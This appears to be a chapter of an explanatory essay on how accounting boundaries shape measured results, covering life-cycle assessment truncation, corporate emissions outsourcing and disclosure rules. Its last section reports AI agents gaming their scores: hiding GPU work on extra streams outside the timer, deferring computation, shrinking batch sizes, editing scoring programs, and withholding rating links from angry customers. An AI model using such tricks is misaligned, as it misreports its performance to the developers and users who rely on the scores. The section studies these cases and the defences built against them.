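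Lenzen found that adding tiers brings an assessment close to completeness faster in some industries than in others, so two assessments that stop at the same tier may not be comparable. Buyers could still rank products correctly if every assessment missed 40 percent, but they may not be able to when the missing shares differ. Suppose one bottle has a measured footprint of 60 grams and its assessment misses 20 percent of the total, while another measures 50 grams and its assessment misses half. Their full footprints are 75 and 100 grams, so a buyer who trusts the published figures picks the worse bottle, even if both assessors followed the same rule.

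### Checking against a total

Input-output tables can help with the circularity of cut-offs because their industries add up to the whole economy. The footprints of everything that final customers buy should therefore add up to the emissions of all industries. In the one-industry example with $A = 0.5$, customers who buy 100 euros' worth of output cause 200 euros' worth of production. If producing each euro of output emits a kilogram of carbon dioxide, the industry emits 200 kilograms. Assessments that all stop after one upstream tier would add up to 150 kilograms, so 50 kilograms in the national statistics would be missing from every product's footprint.

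Suh describes a similar check for a single process, which uses a monetary balance. The value of what a firm sells equals the value of its purchases plus its value added, which is mainly wages, profits and taxes. Suppose the dairy sells milk for 100,000 euros and has a value added of 25,000. Its purchases must then total 75,000 euros. If the assessor has traced only 60,000, the remaining 15,000 went on purchases the assessor has not identified. If the industries most likely to have supplied them emit an average of 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro, those purchases account for about 6 tonnes.

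In a hybrid LCA, the assessor uses detailed process data where they exist and input-output averages for the rest. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez distinguish two kinds of gap that the averages can fill. In the first, the assessor knows that a car factory buys electricity, and how much, but not how the supplier generates it. In the second, the assessor does not know that the factory buys computer services at all, and can only infer it from the car industry's average purchases.

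The second kind of gap is harder to fill without counting things twice. The average car maker's purchases include steel, which the assessor has already counted. Agez and colleagues therefore needed a rule to decide which average inputs to add to each of thousands of processes and which to drop. Dropping too much leaves some truncation, and dropping too little makes the footprint too high.

The total can also have gaps. Input-output tables cover money better than pollution. The global table that Agez and colleagues used tracked 35 kinds of emission, while ecoinvent tracked about 700. When they extended the table with estimates from US data, the estimate of the world's climate impact rose by less than 0.2 percent, but the estimate of toxic effects on fresh water rose by about 65 percent. Totals for pollutants may also come from official registers that have their own thresholds. Suh cites an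 estimate that American oil and gas extraction released 1,700 times as much barium as the national register recorded for all the industries it covered. An assessment that missed nearly all the barium would pass a check against such a total.

Even with complete data, an assessor has to decide where to draw a product's boundary, such as whether a car's footprint should include employees' lunches. One study that Suh describes compared two estimates of the ammonia emissions behind a passenger car. The input-output estimate was about forty times the process-based one, almost entirely because of food in staff canteens and at business meals. German law requires larger companies to provide lunchrooms, so their employees' lunches appear in the input-output table as an industrial input. If the same people had brought sandwiches from home, the food would have been recorded as private consumption. Agez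 and colleagues trace much of their correction for land use to the same source, since farmland supplies the hotels and restaurants that businesses pay for.

### The case against completeness

Supporters of hybrid LCA admit that input-output data are rough, but they argue that truncation does more harm. Lenzen estimated that individual entries in the Australian input-output table could be wrong by 20 to 80 percent. The energy footprints he calculated from them had errors of only about 10 to 20 percent, because a footprint adds up many entries and random errors partly cancel. Truncation errors don't cancel because they all go in the same direction.

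Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, constructed an example in which filling a gap in the data makes an assessment less accurate. In their imaginary economy, which produces corn, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn, the true footprint of a kilogram of popcorn is 3.55 kilograms of carbon dioxide. An assessor who has no data on corn and leaves it out gets 2.36, which is 34 percent too low. A hybrid assessor fills the gap with the average for agriculture, a sector that combines corn and wheat. But wheat emits five times as much as corn per dollar, so using the average gives each kilogram of corn a footprint of 7.03 kilograms instead of 2.39. The estimate for popcorn rises to 5.87, which is 65 percent too high, so completing the boundary nearly doubles the size of the error. The error is systematic, because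 corn is always cleaner than the average for its sector.

Pomponi and Lenzen's reply, *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results* (2018), accepts the mathematics but objects that the example is unlike any real economy. It measures how tightly industries depend on one another with the dominant eigenvalue of $A$, which plays roughly the role that 0.5 did in the one-industry case. The eigenvalue is 0.12 for the popcorn economy, 0.39 for Rwanda, 0.71 for the United States and 0.82 for Italy. In a one-industry economy with a value of 0.12, stopping after one upstream tier would capture almost 99 percent of the total. At 0.71 it would capture only half. The example therefore makes truncation look unusually harmless. It also combines two unusually different crops. If corn and wheat emitted 2 and 4 kilograms per dollar instead of 1 and 5, the averaging error in the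 pure input-output version of the model would fall from 64 to 25 percent.

Neither side has a complete, detailed model of a real economy to test its claim against. The counterexample shows that a wider boundary can make a particular figure less accurate, and the reply gives good reason to think that truncation is usually larger than the example suggests. An assessor can use the averages to find the large gaps and then collect specific data there, which is close to what Ward and colleagues recommend.

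Yang and Heijungs (2019), in *Moving from completing system boundaries to more realistic modeling of the economy*, make a more basic objection, which would apply even if the data were perfect. People use life-cycle assessments to make decisions, so they want to know what would change as a result. Modeling the complete supply chain does not show this, because the model assumes that every process grows and shrinks in proportion to demand and that prices never change.

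Yang and Heijungs use the example of American corn ethanol. In a fully linked world economy, a complete boundary would include the Chinese stuffed-animal industry, but there is no evidence that American ethanol has affected it. It is much more likely that diverting corn to fuel raises crop prices, which leads farmers elsewhere to clear new land. This clearing may determine whether ethanol reduces emissions at all, but an assessment that only followed the ethanol plant's supply chain would miss it, because those farmers don't supply the plant. Yang and Heijungs recommend choosing the boundary to suit the decision, with a wider one for larger changes. They expect a wide boundary to overstate the effect of a small change.

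Pomponi and Lenzen largely agree about the method's limits, saying that input-output tables describe past dependencies and are not meant to forecast the effects of a change. The two camps therefore disagree less about the facts than about which question an assessment should answer. For an agent that can move activities, the question about change matters more. A completeness check might reveal everything outside the delivery firm's boundary, but finding how much hiring the contractor added requires comparing what happens with and without it.

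### Two boundaries for one prompt

Assessors rarely publish both a narrow and a wide figure for the same activity, but Google has done so for its Gemini chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the electricity that the median text prompt used in May 2025. The result was 0.10 watt-hours under a narrow approach similar to earlier studies, and 0.24 watt-hours under the comprehensive approach the paper recommends.

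The narrow approach counts only the specialized chips that run the model and gives 0.10 watt-hours per prompt. The comprehensive approach, which gives 0.24, also counts the ordinary processors and memory that support those chips, idle machines kept ready for extra traffic, and overheads such as cooling. The narrow figure also covers only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy use per prompt. Across all of Google's centres, the chips alone used 0.14 watt-hours per prompt. Choosing efficient sites therefore accounts for 0.04 watt-hours of the difference between the two figures, and the narrower boundary accounts for the other 0.10.

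| Component (all data centres) | Watt-hours per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The narrow boundary leaves out 42 percent of the comprehensive total if both cover the same sites, and the published narrow figure leaves out 58 percent. The company owns the meters, and the chain is short and far less complex than a national economy.

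Even the comprehensive figure excludes the energy used to train the model and the energy used by networks outside Google's data centres and by the user's phone or laptop. Elsworth and colleagues leave training to future work. They exclude the networks and devices because Google does not have operational control over them, the same test that some companies use to decide which emissions are theirs.

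Reporting a median also leaves out most of the effect of the small share of prompts that use a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts barely change the median, which is why Elsworth and colleagues consider it a better guide to a typical prompt. But multiplying the median by the number of prompts would not give the service's total energy use, and would probably underestimate it. An outsider who wanted to check the figure against Google's total consumption would need the mean.

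The gap between 0.10 and 0.24 does not show that earlier researchers chose a narrow boundary to make AI look efficient. Most of them had no access to a company's idle machines or cooling systems, and some of their estimates were far higher than Google's. Google argued for the wider boundary even though it had an interest in a low number. The same caution applies to every truncation estimate from Lenzen's onwards, because a missing 50 percent looks the same whether the assessor lacked data, followed a standard or wanted a flattering result. A researcher who wanted to detect a motive would have to observe how people set a boundary when their reward depends on it.

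## How companies responded when only part of their emissions counted

Rating agencies, regulators and investors often judge a company more by the pollution from its own plants than by its suppliers' pollution. Economists have used factory sales, customs records and a change in British law to study how companies responded.

### Selling the plant

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020 in which companies sold polluting plants in the United States. The plants all report to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register covering more than 600 chemicals. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in pollution at each sold plant with the change over the same years at plants that were not sold.

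The researchers found no sign that sold plants became cleaner. Releases did not fall relative to those of unsold plants, whether they counted pounds of chemicals, adjusted for output or weighted each chemical by its toxicity. The new owners did no more to prevent or treat pollution than the old ones had. The buyers' and sellers' other plants did not become cleaner either, so the combined total stayed about the same.

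The sellers' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings nevertheless rose by about 22 percent of a standard deviation, and the environmental part by 27 percent. The sellers also became 4 to 8 percentage points less likely to face an enforcement action by the Environmental Protection Agency, against an average likelihood of 7.4 percent. Some of that drop is probably automatic, because a company is no longer responsible for how a plant runs after selling it. On conference calls after the sales, the sellers talked more about improvements in their environmental policies.

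The timing suggests that outside pressure prompted many of the sales. Duchin and colleagues found that bad publicity over an environmental incident nearly doubled the likelihood of selling a polluting plant, raising it by 1.3 percentage points. Such incidents were unrelated to sales of assets that release no toxic chemicals. Companies were also more likely to sell heavily polluting plants than cleaner ones.

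The buyers tended to face less scrutiny. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating. Many were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, so the seller could keep using what the plant made. Duchin and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence of a "cosmetic redrawing of firm boundaries". Raters and regulators still held each company responsible for the plants it owned, so the accounting boundary stayed fixed while the plant moved across it. This kind of relocation leaves total pollution unchanged.

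The study has several limits. Companies choose which plants to sell, and comparing them with unsold plants can only partly correct for that. The study covers toxic chemicals rather than greenhouse gases, so applying the result to carbon targets is an inference. Duchin and colleagues explain in an earlier version that the sample leaves out private equity firms and other financial buyers, though some of those buyers may face very little public pressure. The buyers in the sample were not obviously worse owners. The listed ones released fewer toxic chemicals than the sellers and had better environmental ratings, though they were much smaller.

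Selling a plant can even improve environmental performance. In *Environmental Performance and the Market for Corporate Assets*, Berchicci, Dowell and King (2017) studied thousands of plant acquisitions using the same federal register. A plant's environmental performance improved when a clean firm bought it from a dirtier one. When a dirtier firm bought from a cleaner one, the buyer's other plants in the same industry improved. They propose that skills in controlling pollution pass between plants that come under the same owner. Their earlier paper, *Environmental capabilities and corporate strategy* (2012), found that firms with superior skills of this kind were more likely to buy nearby plants whose skills were inferior.

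Both findings could be true, because the average change can be zero even if some plants improve and others get worse. But Duchin and colleagues also looked for improvement at the buyers' other plants and found none. The effect of a sale on pollution seems to depend on who buys the plant, which the seller's own record doesn't show.

### Buying from abroad

A company can also move emissions without selling anything, by buying parts it used to make. Dai, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Outsourcing Climate Change*, looked for this in 1,557 US firms between 2006 and 2018. They combined emissions figures from Trucost, a commercial data provider, with customs records of what each firm imported from each country. They excluded imports from a firm's own foreign subsidiaries, so only purchases from other companies counted as outsourcing.

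Firms with high scope 1 emissions generally also have high upstream scope 3 emissions, which come from the goods and services they buy. An increase of one standard deviation in scope 1 emissions was associated with an increase of about 19 percent in upstream scope 3 emissions. When scope 1 made up a smaller share of a firm's total, scope 3 made up a larger share, which suggests outsourcing. This trade-off was stronger in firms that imported more. The trade-off alone is weak evidence of outsourcing, because the shares have to add up to 100 percent.

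Sudden changes in political pressure provide a better test. Dai and colleagues used congressional elections that environmentally minded candidates narrowly won, since the outcome of a very close race is nearly random. They also used jumps in the number of federal pollution inspections in a state. After these events, importing weakened the usual link between a firm's own emissions and its suppliers' emissions more than before. The researchers found no such effect for made-up events.

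As the pressure increased, firms became more likely to look for a foreign supplier and less likely to invest in cutting pollution. A company would behave this way if moving a tonne of emissions abroad cost less than eliminating it. Firms with high ESG ratings and environmentally minded chief executives outsourced more of their emissions, perhaps because they had a reputation to protect. Firms with environmentally minded customers and large shareholders outsourced less.

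Companies also buy from abroad because wages are lower or because a supplier is better at the work. Dai and colleagues write in the abstract of a later version that ordinary offshoring, differences in regulation and supply-chain shocks do not fully explain the pattern, though these might still explain a good deal of it. The study also compares firms under more and less pressure to cut pollution, not firms with different accounting boundaries, so it can't isolate the effect of leaving scope 3 out.

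### A mandate that stopped at scope 2

A British rule comes closer to such a test. For financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013, the United Kingdom required its listed companies to publish their scope 1 and 2 emissions, but not scope 3. The government had considered including some scope 3 emissions, but only a fifth of the companies, investors and trade associations that responded to its consultation supported this. Those in favour warned that companies could otherwise reduce their reported emissions by outsourcing.

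Deng, Hung and Wang (2024), in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, compared 321 UK firms with 522 firms from elsewhere in Europe, from five years before the disclosure rule to five years after it. Relative to the other firms, the UK firms reduced their scope 1 and 2 emissions, while their upstream scope 3 emissions rose by 4.3 percent. The total did not change detectably.

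The link between scope 1 and scope 3 emissions also weakened. Before the rule, a UK firm that cut 100 tonnes from scope 1 typically had 73 tonnes less in scope 3, compared with only 56 tonnes less afterwards. The shift was stronger among firms that had emitted a lot before the rule, had few environmental policies, or bought from countries with weak environmental protection. The results held in several alternative samples, and they disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the rule had arrived in 2010.

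The scope 3 figures are the weakest part of this evidence. Fewer than 6 percent of the firms disclosed theirs, so Trucost estimated nearly all of them. In *Scope 3 Emissions*, a discussion of the study, Zuo (2024) points out that the estimates come from what each firm spent on inputs, so a supplier's price increase can raise a firm's estimate even if emissions don't rise.

This matters because spending did go up. Deng and colleagues found that the UK firms' sales and cost of goods sold both rose relative to those of the other firms, while scope 3 emissions per pound of sales stayed about the same. They suggest that suppliers charged more for taking on the emissions and that the firms passed the cost on to customers. In support, they show that the estimated rise in costs shrinks by about half and is no longer statistically significant once they control for scope 3. But scope 3 figures calculated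 from spending will track spending whatever the cause, and the UK firms may simply have bought and sold more.

Outsourcing may not explain all of the increase in suppliers' emissions. The typical UK firm in the sample emitted about 24,000 tonnes itself, and its suppliers emitted about 157,000 tonnes on its behalf, so a 4.3 percent increase in the suppliers' figure is about 6,800 tonnes. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that the rule reduced scope 1 emissions by 8 percent, or about 1,900 tonnes for this firm. Unless the outsourced work had also used a lot of purchased electricity, the suppliers would have had to emit about three and a half times as much as the firm did for the same work. That is possible for some products, but growth or higher prices could account for much of the increase.

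Deng and colleagues therefore also examined the suppliers' own scope 1 emissions, which are easier to measure. Emissions rose at 891 listed foreign suppliers to UK firms and fell at 675 suppliers to the other European firms. They also fell at suppliers in the UK, which had to follow the new rule themselves. The increase was larger at foreign suppliers that had more UK customers or had served them for longer.

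This is the best evidence in the study that real emissions moved. But a supplier's scope 1 figure covers production for all its customers, and Zuo asks how anyone could allocate it among them. The two groups of suppliers also came from different mixes of countries. After the United States and Japan, the UK firms relied most on suppliers from France, Germany and Australia, and the other firms on suppliers from South Korea, China and Taiwan. Changes in those economies could have affected one group more than the other. Private suppliers, which might be the most willing to take on emissions, are missing from the data.

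### Studies that found no shift

Other researchers have found little or no evidence of this kind of relocation. Jouvenot and Krueger, whose work Deng and colleagues describe, studied the same British rule and also found lower scope 1 and 2 emissions, but no change in scope 3. They used a different data provider and studied only UK firms that had already been disclosing their emissions voluntarily. Ben-David and colleagues found that multinational companies based in countries with strict environmental rules emitted less at home and more abroad, but found little evidence of a shift to foreign suppliers.

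*Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* (Carter, Lee and Yu, 2024) reviews two studies of the European Union's carbon market. One compared the emissions of the same multinational companies inside and outside the EU, and the other examined trade flows. Neither found that production had moved to escape the carbon price. A carbon price gives firms a more direct reason to move production than a disclosure rule does, so these results should make us cautious about claims that disclosure rules cause large shifts in production.

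Zuo also summarizes a 2023 article by Arik Levinson, who asked whether rich countries outsource their pollution. Levinson found that the mix of manufactured goods that 24 high-income countries import is less carbon-intensive than the mix they export. Rich countries tend to specialize in industries that need a lot of capital and skill, and those industries are relatively polluting. He concluded that regulation had not caused outsourcing.

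However, his method can miss the problem that the delivery firm created. He multiplied the value of each imported product by the pollution that making it would cause in a rich country. That shows whether countries are importing dirtier kinds of goods, but not whether the foreign factory is dirtier than the domestic one it replaced. The same method would treat the delivery contractor's old vans as if they were as clean as the firm's own. National averages can also hide what a minority of firms do under pressure.

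Together, these studies make it likely that some companies moved emissions to suppliers when only their own emissions attracted attention. The amount they moved, and the share of it that the narrow boundary caused, are much less certain.

### When scope 3 might count

If a narrow accounting boundary leads companies to outsource work, a wider one should lead them to bring some of it back. Carter and colleagues tested this by studying how companies reacted when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered making them disclose scope 3 emissions. The SEC asked for comments on climate disclosure in March 2021 and proposed a rule a year later. The proposal would have required larger listed companies to report scope 3 emissions if these were material or part of a company's targets. The final rule of March 2024 dropped the requirement, so the study measures reactions to a possible requirement.

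The researchers compared 1,549 firms that would have been covered with 640 smaller firms that would have been exempt, from 2018 to 2023. Relative to the exempt firms, the covered firms reduced the volume of their imports, measured in shipping containers and adjusted for sales, by 8.4 percent of a standard deviation. This is about 31 percent of the sample average, because imports vary enormously between firms and more than half of the yearly observations are zero.

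Tariffs, the pandemic and a general trend toward bringing production home could also have reduced imports in those years. Carter and colleagues excluded goods from China, then looked only at imports from Canada and Mexico, and also compared firms just above and just below the size limit for exemption. The reduction appeared each time. The most convincing check is that imports from foreign subsidiaries did not fall. Those goods were exposed to the same disruptions, but the subsidiaries' emissions already counted in the parent company's scope 1, so the proposal gave the parent no new reason to stop buying from them.

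The pattern across firms also fits. The reduction was concentrated in industries with high-emission supply chains and among firms that had not been disclosing emissions voluntarily. It was larger for firms that operated in both California and the EU, where lawmakers were planning scope 3 rules of their own. Firms that depended on imported minerals, which are hard to replace, did not cut back.

Whether the climate benefited is less clear, because the study measures imports rather than the emissions behind them. The import data cover physical goods but not services, and the researchers could not tell how much work went to domestic suppliers, whose emissions would also fall under scope 3. Managers of the covered firms talked more about in-house production on earnings calls, but that does not show that the firms did more of it. Even if they did, moving work in-house only shifts its emissions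 from scope 3 to scope 1. Total emissions fall only if the company does the work more cleanly than the supplier did.

There are some signs that this happened. Imports fell more from heavily polluting countries, and the covered firms improved on several measures of environmental effort. Carter and colleagues also cite a study by Cho and colleagues, which found that suppliers cut their emissions after customers began to disclose scope 3 emissions voluntarily. Researchers should soon be able to study mandatory disclosure too. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Chart on Global Climate Disclosure Regimes* (2026) lists a California law that covers all three scopes for companies with annual revenue above $1 billion.

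### A model of making and buying

Mahieux and colleagues offer a model that connects the two kinds of response. Each of $N$ firms chooses an amount $q$ to produce itself and an amount $f$ to buy from a foreign supplier that they all share. Each unit brings in 1 in revenue, and the firm's costs are

$$\frac{q^2}{2} + \frac{f^2}{2} + c\,qf.$$

The number $c$ measures how easily in-house and outsourced production replace each other. When $c$ is high, making more in-house raises the cost of buying more from outside, so a firm that cuts one will expand the other.

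Each unit of production adds one unit of emissions on average, wherever it takes place. Emissions later cause two kinds of loss. Each firm loses $k_T$ per unit of its own emissions, including those the supplier produces on its behalf, for instance because of new climate policies. It also loses $k_P$ per unit of everybody's emissions, through storms and floods. Managers want a high share price, and investors reduce the price by the losses they expect. But investors can't observe production directly, so they rely on emissions reports, which may be inaccurate.

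Let $\beta_D$ be the precision of the reports on firms' own emissions, from 0 for worthless to 1 for perfect, and $\beta_S$ the precision of the supplier's report. Firms then choose

$$q = \frac{1-(k_T+k_P)\beta_D - c\,[1-(k_T+k_PN)\beta_S]}{1-c^2},$$

$$f = \frac{1-(k_T+k_PN)\beta_S - c\,[1-(k_T+k_P)\beta_D]}{1-c^2}.$$

The supplier reports one total for all its customers, so its report becomes less informative about any single firm as the number of firms grows, and $\beta_S$ can't exceed $1/N$.

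Suppose there are two firms, both kinds of loss are 0.2 and $c$ is 0.5. The table shows what each firm does under different reporting rules. The net benefit per firm is revenue minus production costs and all climate losses.

| What investors can measure | In-house | Outsourced | Total emissions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.13 |
| Firms' own emissions, perfectly | 0.13 | 0.93 | 1.07 | −0.08 |
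| Those and the supplier's total, perfectly | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Best outcome for all firms together | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

When investors can measure only the firms' own emissions, each firm cuts in-house production by 0.53 and buys 0.27 more from the supplier. Half of the reduction therefore leaks to the supplier, and in general the share that leaks equals $c$. Adding the supplier's report brings some production back in-house, which the paper calls reverse leakage. Carter and colleagues observed something similar when US firms expected to have to disclose scope 3 emissions. Even perfect reports do not produce the best outcome, because a firm's share price does not reflect the damage it does to other firms.

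In this model, a narrow boundary never increases total emissions, because $c$ is below 1 and the supplier emits as much per unit as its customers. If the supplier emitted more than twice as much per unit, measuring only the firms' own emissions would increase the total in this example. The delivery firm's contractor was only a fifth dirtier than the firm, but it took over the routes completely, so nothing offset its extra emissions.

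Measuring the supplier does not always help. Mahieux and colleagues prove that it raises the net benefit only if the reports on firms' own emissions are precise enough, namely if

$$\beta_D \ge \frac{(k_T+k_PN)\,\left[1-(1-\beta_S/2)/c\right]}{k_T+k_P}.$$

If the reports on firms' own emissions are poor, firms respond to a good report on the supplier by moving production back to their own plants, whose emissions investors can hardly see. In the example, however, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so measuring the supplier helps no matter how poor the reports on firms' own emissions are. The threshold can be positive only if $c$ is above $1-\beta_S/2$, which is 0.75 with two firms and 0.95 with ten. Firms must therefore be able to switch between making and buying almost freely before reverse leakage is a reason not to measure the supplier.

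In the model, if a regulator can't measure the supplier's emissions, perfect reports on firms' own emissions may be too precise, because they lead firms to outsource too much production. In the example, the best precision is 0.75, which raises the net benefit slightly, from −0.080 to −0.073. As the supplier's report improves, the regulator should also demand more precise reports from the firms. If the regulator always sets the precision of the firms' reports optimally, adding the supplier's report never does harm.

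Scope 3 requires each firm to also report its own share of the supplier's emissions. Whether firms should do this depends on how reliably they can work out that share, since several customers might claim the same tonne, or none might. Individual shares are most useful where a firm's losses depend mainly on its own emissions, as in oil and gas. Investors mostly need the supplier's total where storms and floods are the main threat, as in farming.

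Investors in the model care about emissions only because of the financial losses, so it does not cover people who want a company to pollute less regardless of those losses. Firms in the model also cannot sell a plant to escape regulation. Mahieux and colleagues mention the plant sales that Duchin and colleagues studied but leave such shifts to future research.

### Hardly any evidence on redefinition

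All the responses described so far are examples of relocation. This includes the responses to the SEC's proposal, in which the regulator, not the companies, sought to change what counted. Mahieux and colleagues cite another example, in which firms moved some pollution from plants that had to report under a US greenhouse gas programme to plants that did not.

None of these studies tests whether companies choose a consolidation approach because it gives a lower figure, or leave out scope 3 categories because they are large. The closest evidence is a study by Cohen and colleagues, cited in *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026), that documents widespread misstatement of carbon emissions by US public companies. This evidence is indirect, because a company can also misstate its emissions by getting the numbers wrong within an ordinary boundary.

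In the first year of the rule, Trucost used its own estimates for 38 UK firms instead of the scope 1 figures in their annual reports. Deng and colleagues think Trucost probably did this because it doubted the figures' validity and coverage. This may be another hint that some firms left out operations, but reporting mistakes could have raised the same doubts.

Redefinition could also explain some of the reduction in scope 1 emissions that researchers attribute to the rule. About 40 percent of the UK firms had not disclosed these emissions the year before the rule applied, so Trucost had estimated them. The firms' own figures then replaced most of those estimates. If the firms drew their boundaries more narrowly than Trucost had, the data would show a reduction that never happened. This can't be the whole explanation, since earlier studies found that emissions also fell at firms that had reported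 voluntarily before the rule.

Companies normally left out scope 3 altogether, as the figure of less than 6 percent shows. This can make a target look much more ambitious than it is. Dai and colleagues cite a report that Procter & Gamble promised to halve its emissions by 2030 but applied the promise only to scopes 1 and 2, which made up about 2 percent of its footprint. Keeping the promise would cut its total emissions by about 1 percent if nothing else changed. The company may have wanted an easy target, or it may have promised only what it could control. Businesses that opposed mandatory scope 3 reporting in Britain cited cost, inaccuracy and double counting, which are concerns an honest company could share.

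To separate these motives, a researcher would need to calculate each company's emissions under all three consolidation approaches and check whether companies tend to choose the lowest figure, especially after they adopt a target or tie managers' pay to it. That would require data on every joint venture and lease, which published totals do not include. Factory sales appear in public records and imports on customs forms, but a change of boundary may appear only in a sentence in the notes to a sustainability report. Evidence may therefore be scarce more because redefinition is hard to detect than because it is rare.

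## How AI agents have changed what was measured

Researchers can examine an AI agent's choices more closely than a company's. They can read the code an agent wrote, rerun it under a wider measurement, or lock a file to see whether the agent's score depended on editing it. This access has let them document several cases in which an agent changed what its score counted, including the kind of redefinition that rarely appears in corporate data.

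An agent changes the accounting boundary only when it moves work out of the measurement, shrinks the job being measured, or changes which results enter the score. Much of what people call cheating by AI does none of these. An agent that finds the answers online or copies the expected outputs into its program gets a score it did not earn, but the test still covers everything it covered before.

### The second stream

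*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 calculations, each with a working reference program. As long as the outputs matched, the model's reward was the reference program's running time divided by its own program's running time, so a program that took half as long earned 2.

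A graphics processor takes work from queues called streams. It runs the jobs within each stream in order, but it can work on several streams at once. KernelBench placed start and end markers in the main stream and measured the time between them. The model learned to write programs that did the real work in extra streams. The main stream was then almost empty, so the processor reached the end marker while the calculation was still running.

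Suppose the reference program takes 9 milliseconds. The model's version spends 0.1 milliseconds in the main stream starting the same calculation in a second stream, where it still takes 9 milliseconds. The timer covers only the main stream, so it records 0.1 milliseconds and the reward is 90, although the job really takes 9.1 milliseconds. This is relocation, like hiring the delivery contractor, because the boundary stays around the main stream and the model moves the work outside it.

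The correctness check doesn't catch the trick. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a later benchmark for such programs, explains that the check runs after the timing, and by then the delayed calculation may have finished, so the output can be correct even though the measured time is wrong.

Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs exploited the timer in this way. This produced a reported overall speedup of 18 times, although the calculations ran no faster. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop it, so the researchers changed the timer to wait for every stream a program had opened. After this and other repairs, the average speedup was 3.12 times and the median 1.42 times. The training had therefore produced real improvements too, but the researchers could not distinguish them from the false ones with the original timer.

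### Work done later, and less work

Some programs from the same training run also returned an object that looked like a finished result but held only the inputs and a method for combining them. The calculation ran after the timer stopped, when the correctness check read the numbers, so it fell outside the measured period, like the landfill leak in the year after an assessment's horizon. Users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, spotted this. Li and colleagues then added a check, before the timer stops, that the output is an ordinary block of numbers with memory allocated to it.

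Other programs reduced the amount of work being timed. Each KernelBench task fixes quantities such as the batch size, the number of examples processed together, and the model wrote code that lowered them. If a program takes 8 milliseconds for 64 examples and 2 milliseconds for 16, cutting the batch to 16 makes it look four times faster, though each example still takes 0.125 milliseconds. A life-cycle assessor would say that the functional unit had changed, as if a bulb were rated more efficient because it lit a smaller room. Even a perfect timer would not help, because it would correctly time a smaller job than the designer asked for.

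The model also learned to write programs that stored results and returned them when a new input occupied the same place in memory as an old one. Such answers should fail the correctness check, since the new input has different values. But the check allowed small differences, and a few of these programs passed.

Other developers have found the same tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports agents that hid work on unmonitored streams, deferred it until the correctness check, or wrote programs that stopped doing the calculation after passing validation once. In *KernelBench v0.1*, a redesigned version of its benchmark, the Scaling Intelligence Lab lists the use of a second stream among common exploit patterns and warns that new exploits appear after it patches the known ones.

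These reports make it unlikely that the second stream was a quirk of one training run. They don't show how common such behaviour is outside this kind of work, because the benchmarks time programs in similar ways and so have similar gaps for agents to exploit. The figure of 32.8 percent describes one model during its first training procedure, before the developers stepped in. It would probably have risen with a longer run, since nothing in the reward discouraged the trick.

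### Open and locked scorers

A controlled test can compare agents that can move the boundary with agents that cannot. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), an agent receives a folder with data, a program that trains a small prediction model, and a program that scores the model. The agent has to improve the model's score at predicting credit risk, classifying images, or judging the sentiment of a text. The prompt does not suggest tampering. If the agent edits the scoring program to report a higher number, it is doing what theorists call reward tampering.

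The benchmark also records whether the agent reads the test data during training, which would let it look up answers. Atinafu and Cohen ran 240 episodes with each of two language models under each of four conditions, and no agent tried this.

| Condition | Can edits to the scorer change the score? | Can the agent read test data while training? | Episodes with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
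| Everything open | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Test data blocked | Yes | No | 50% |
| Scorer locked | No | Yes | 0% |
| Both protections | No | No | 0% |

The zeros follow partly from the design. When the scorer is locked, the benchmark takes the score from an untouched copy outside the folder, so edits inside the folder can't change the score. Comparing the first two rows is more informative, since it shows that closing one opening had no effect on the other. Locking the scorer also made the median run about 25 to 31 percent longer.

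Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripts that cheat on purpose. The scripts succeeded in every episode unless both protections were in place. These results show what is possible in the folder, but they don't indicate how agents tend to behave.

The 50 percent rate is a poor guide to the agents people use today. The tests used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen1.5 model with 7 billion. Both are years old and far smaller than the models behind commercial coding agents. The benchmark counts any edit to the scoring program as attempted tampering, but a weak model may edit the wrong file out of confusion. The rate was also 50 percent for both models when averaged over two agent designs. If one design always edited the scorer and the other never did, the average would be the same, and it would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of designs.

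### Choosing which customers and sales to count

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested larger models in eight invented settings, including two where the agent can choose what enters its score.

In one test, the model answers customers' questions for a software company and is supposed to send each customer a link to rate its performance when the conversation ends. Another language model plays the customers, some friendly and some belligerent. A model aiming for a high average has an incentive to withhold the link from the belligerent ones. If seven customers would give 5 points and three would give 1, the average is 3.8 when all ten rate the model and 5 when only the satisfied ones do, though the service is the same. The model redefines the measure by dropping below-average items, and it needs no access to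 scoring code to do so.

The researchers measured how much more often a model left out the rating link for belligerent customers than for friendly ones. The difference could have other causes. The model may leave out the link because asking an angry person for a rating can seem tactless, or a long argument may reach the ten-message limit before the model says goodbye.

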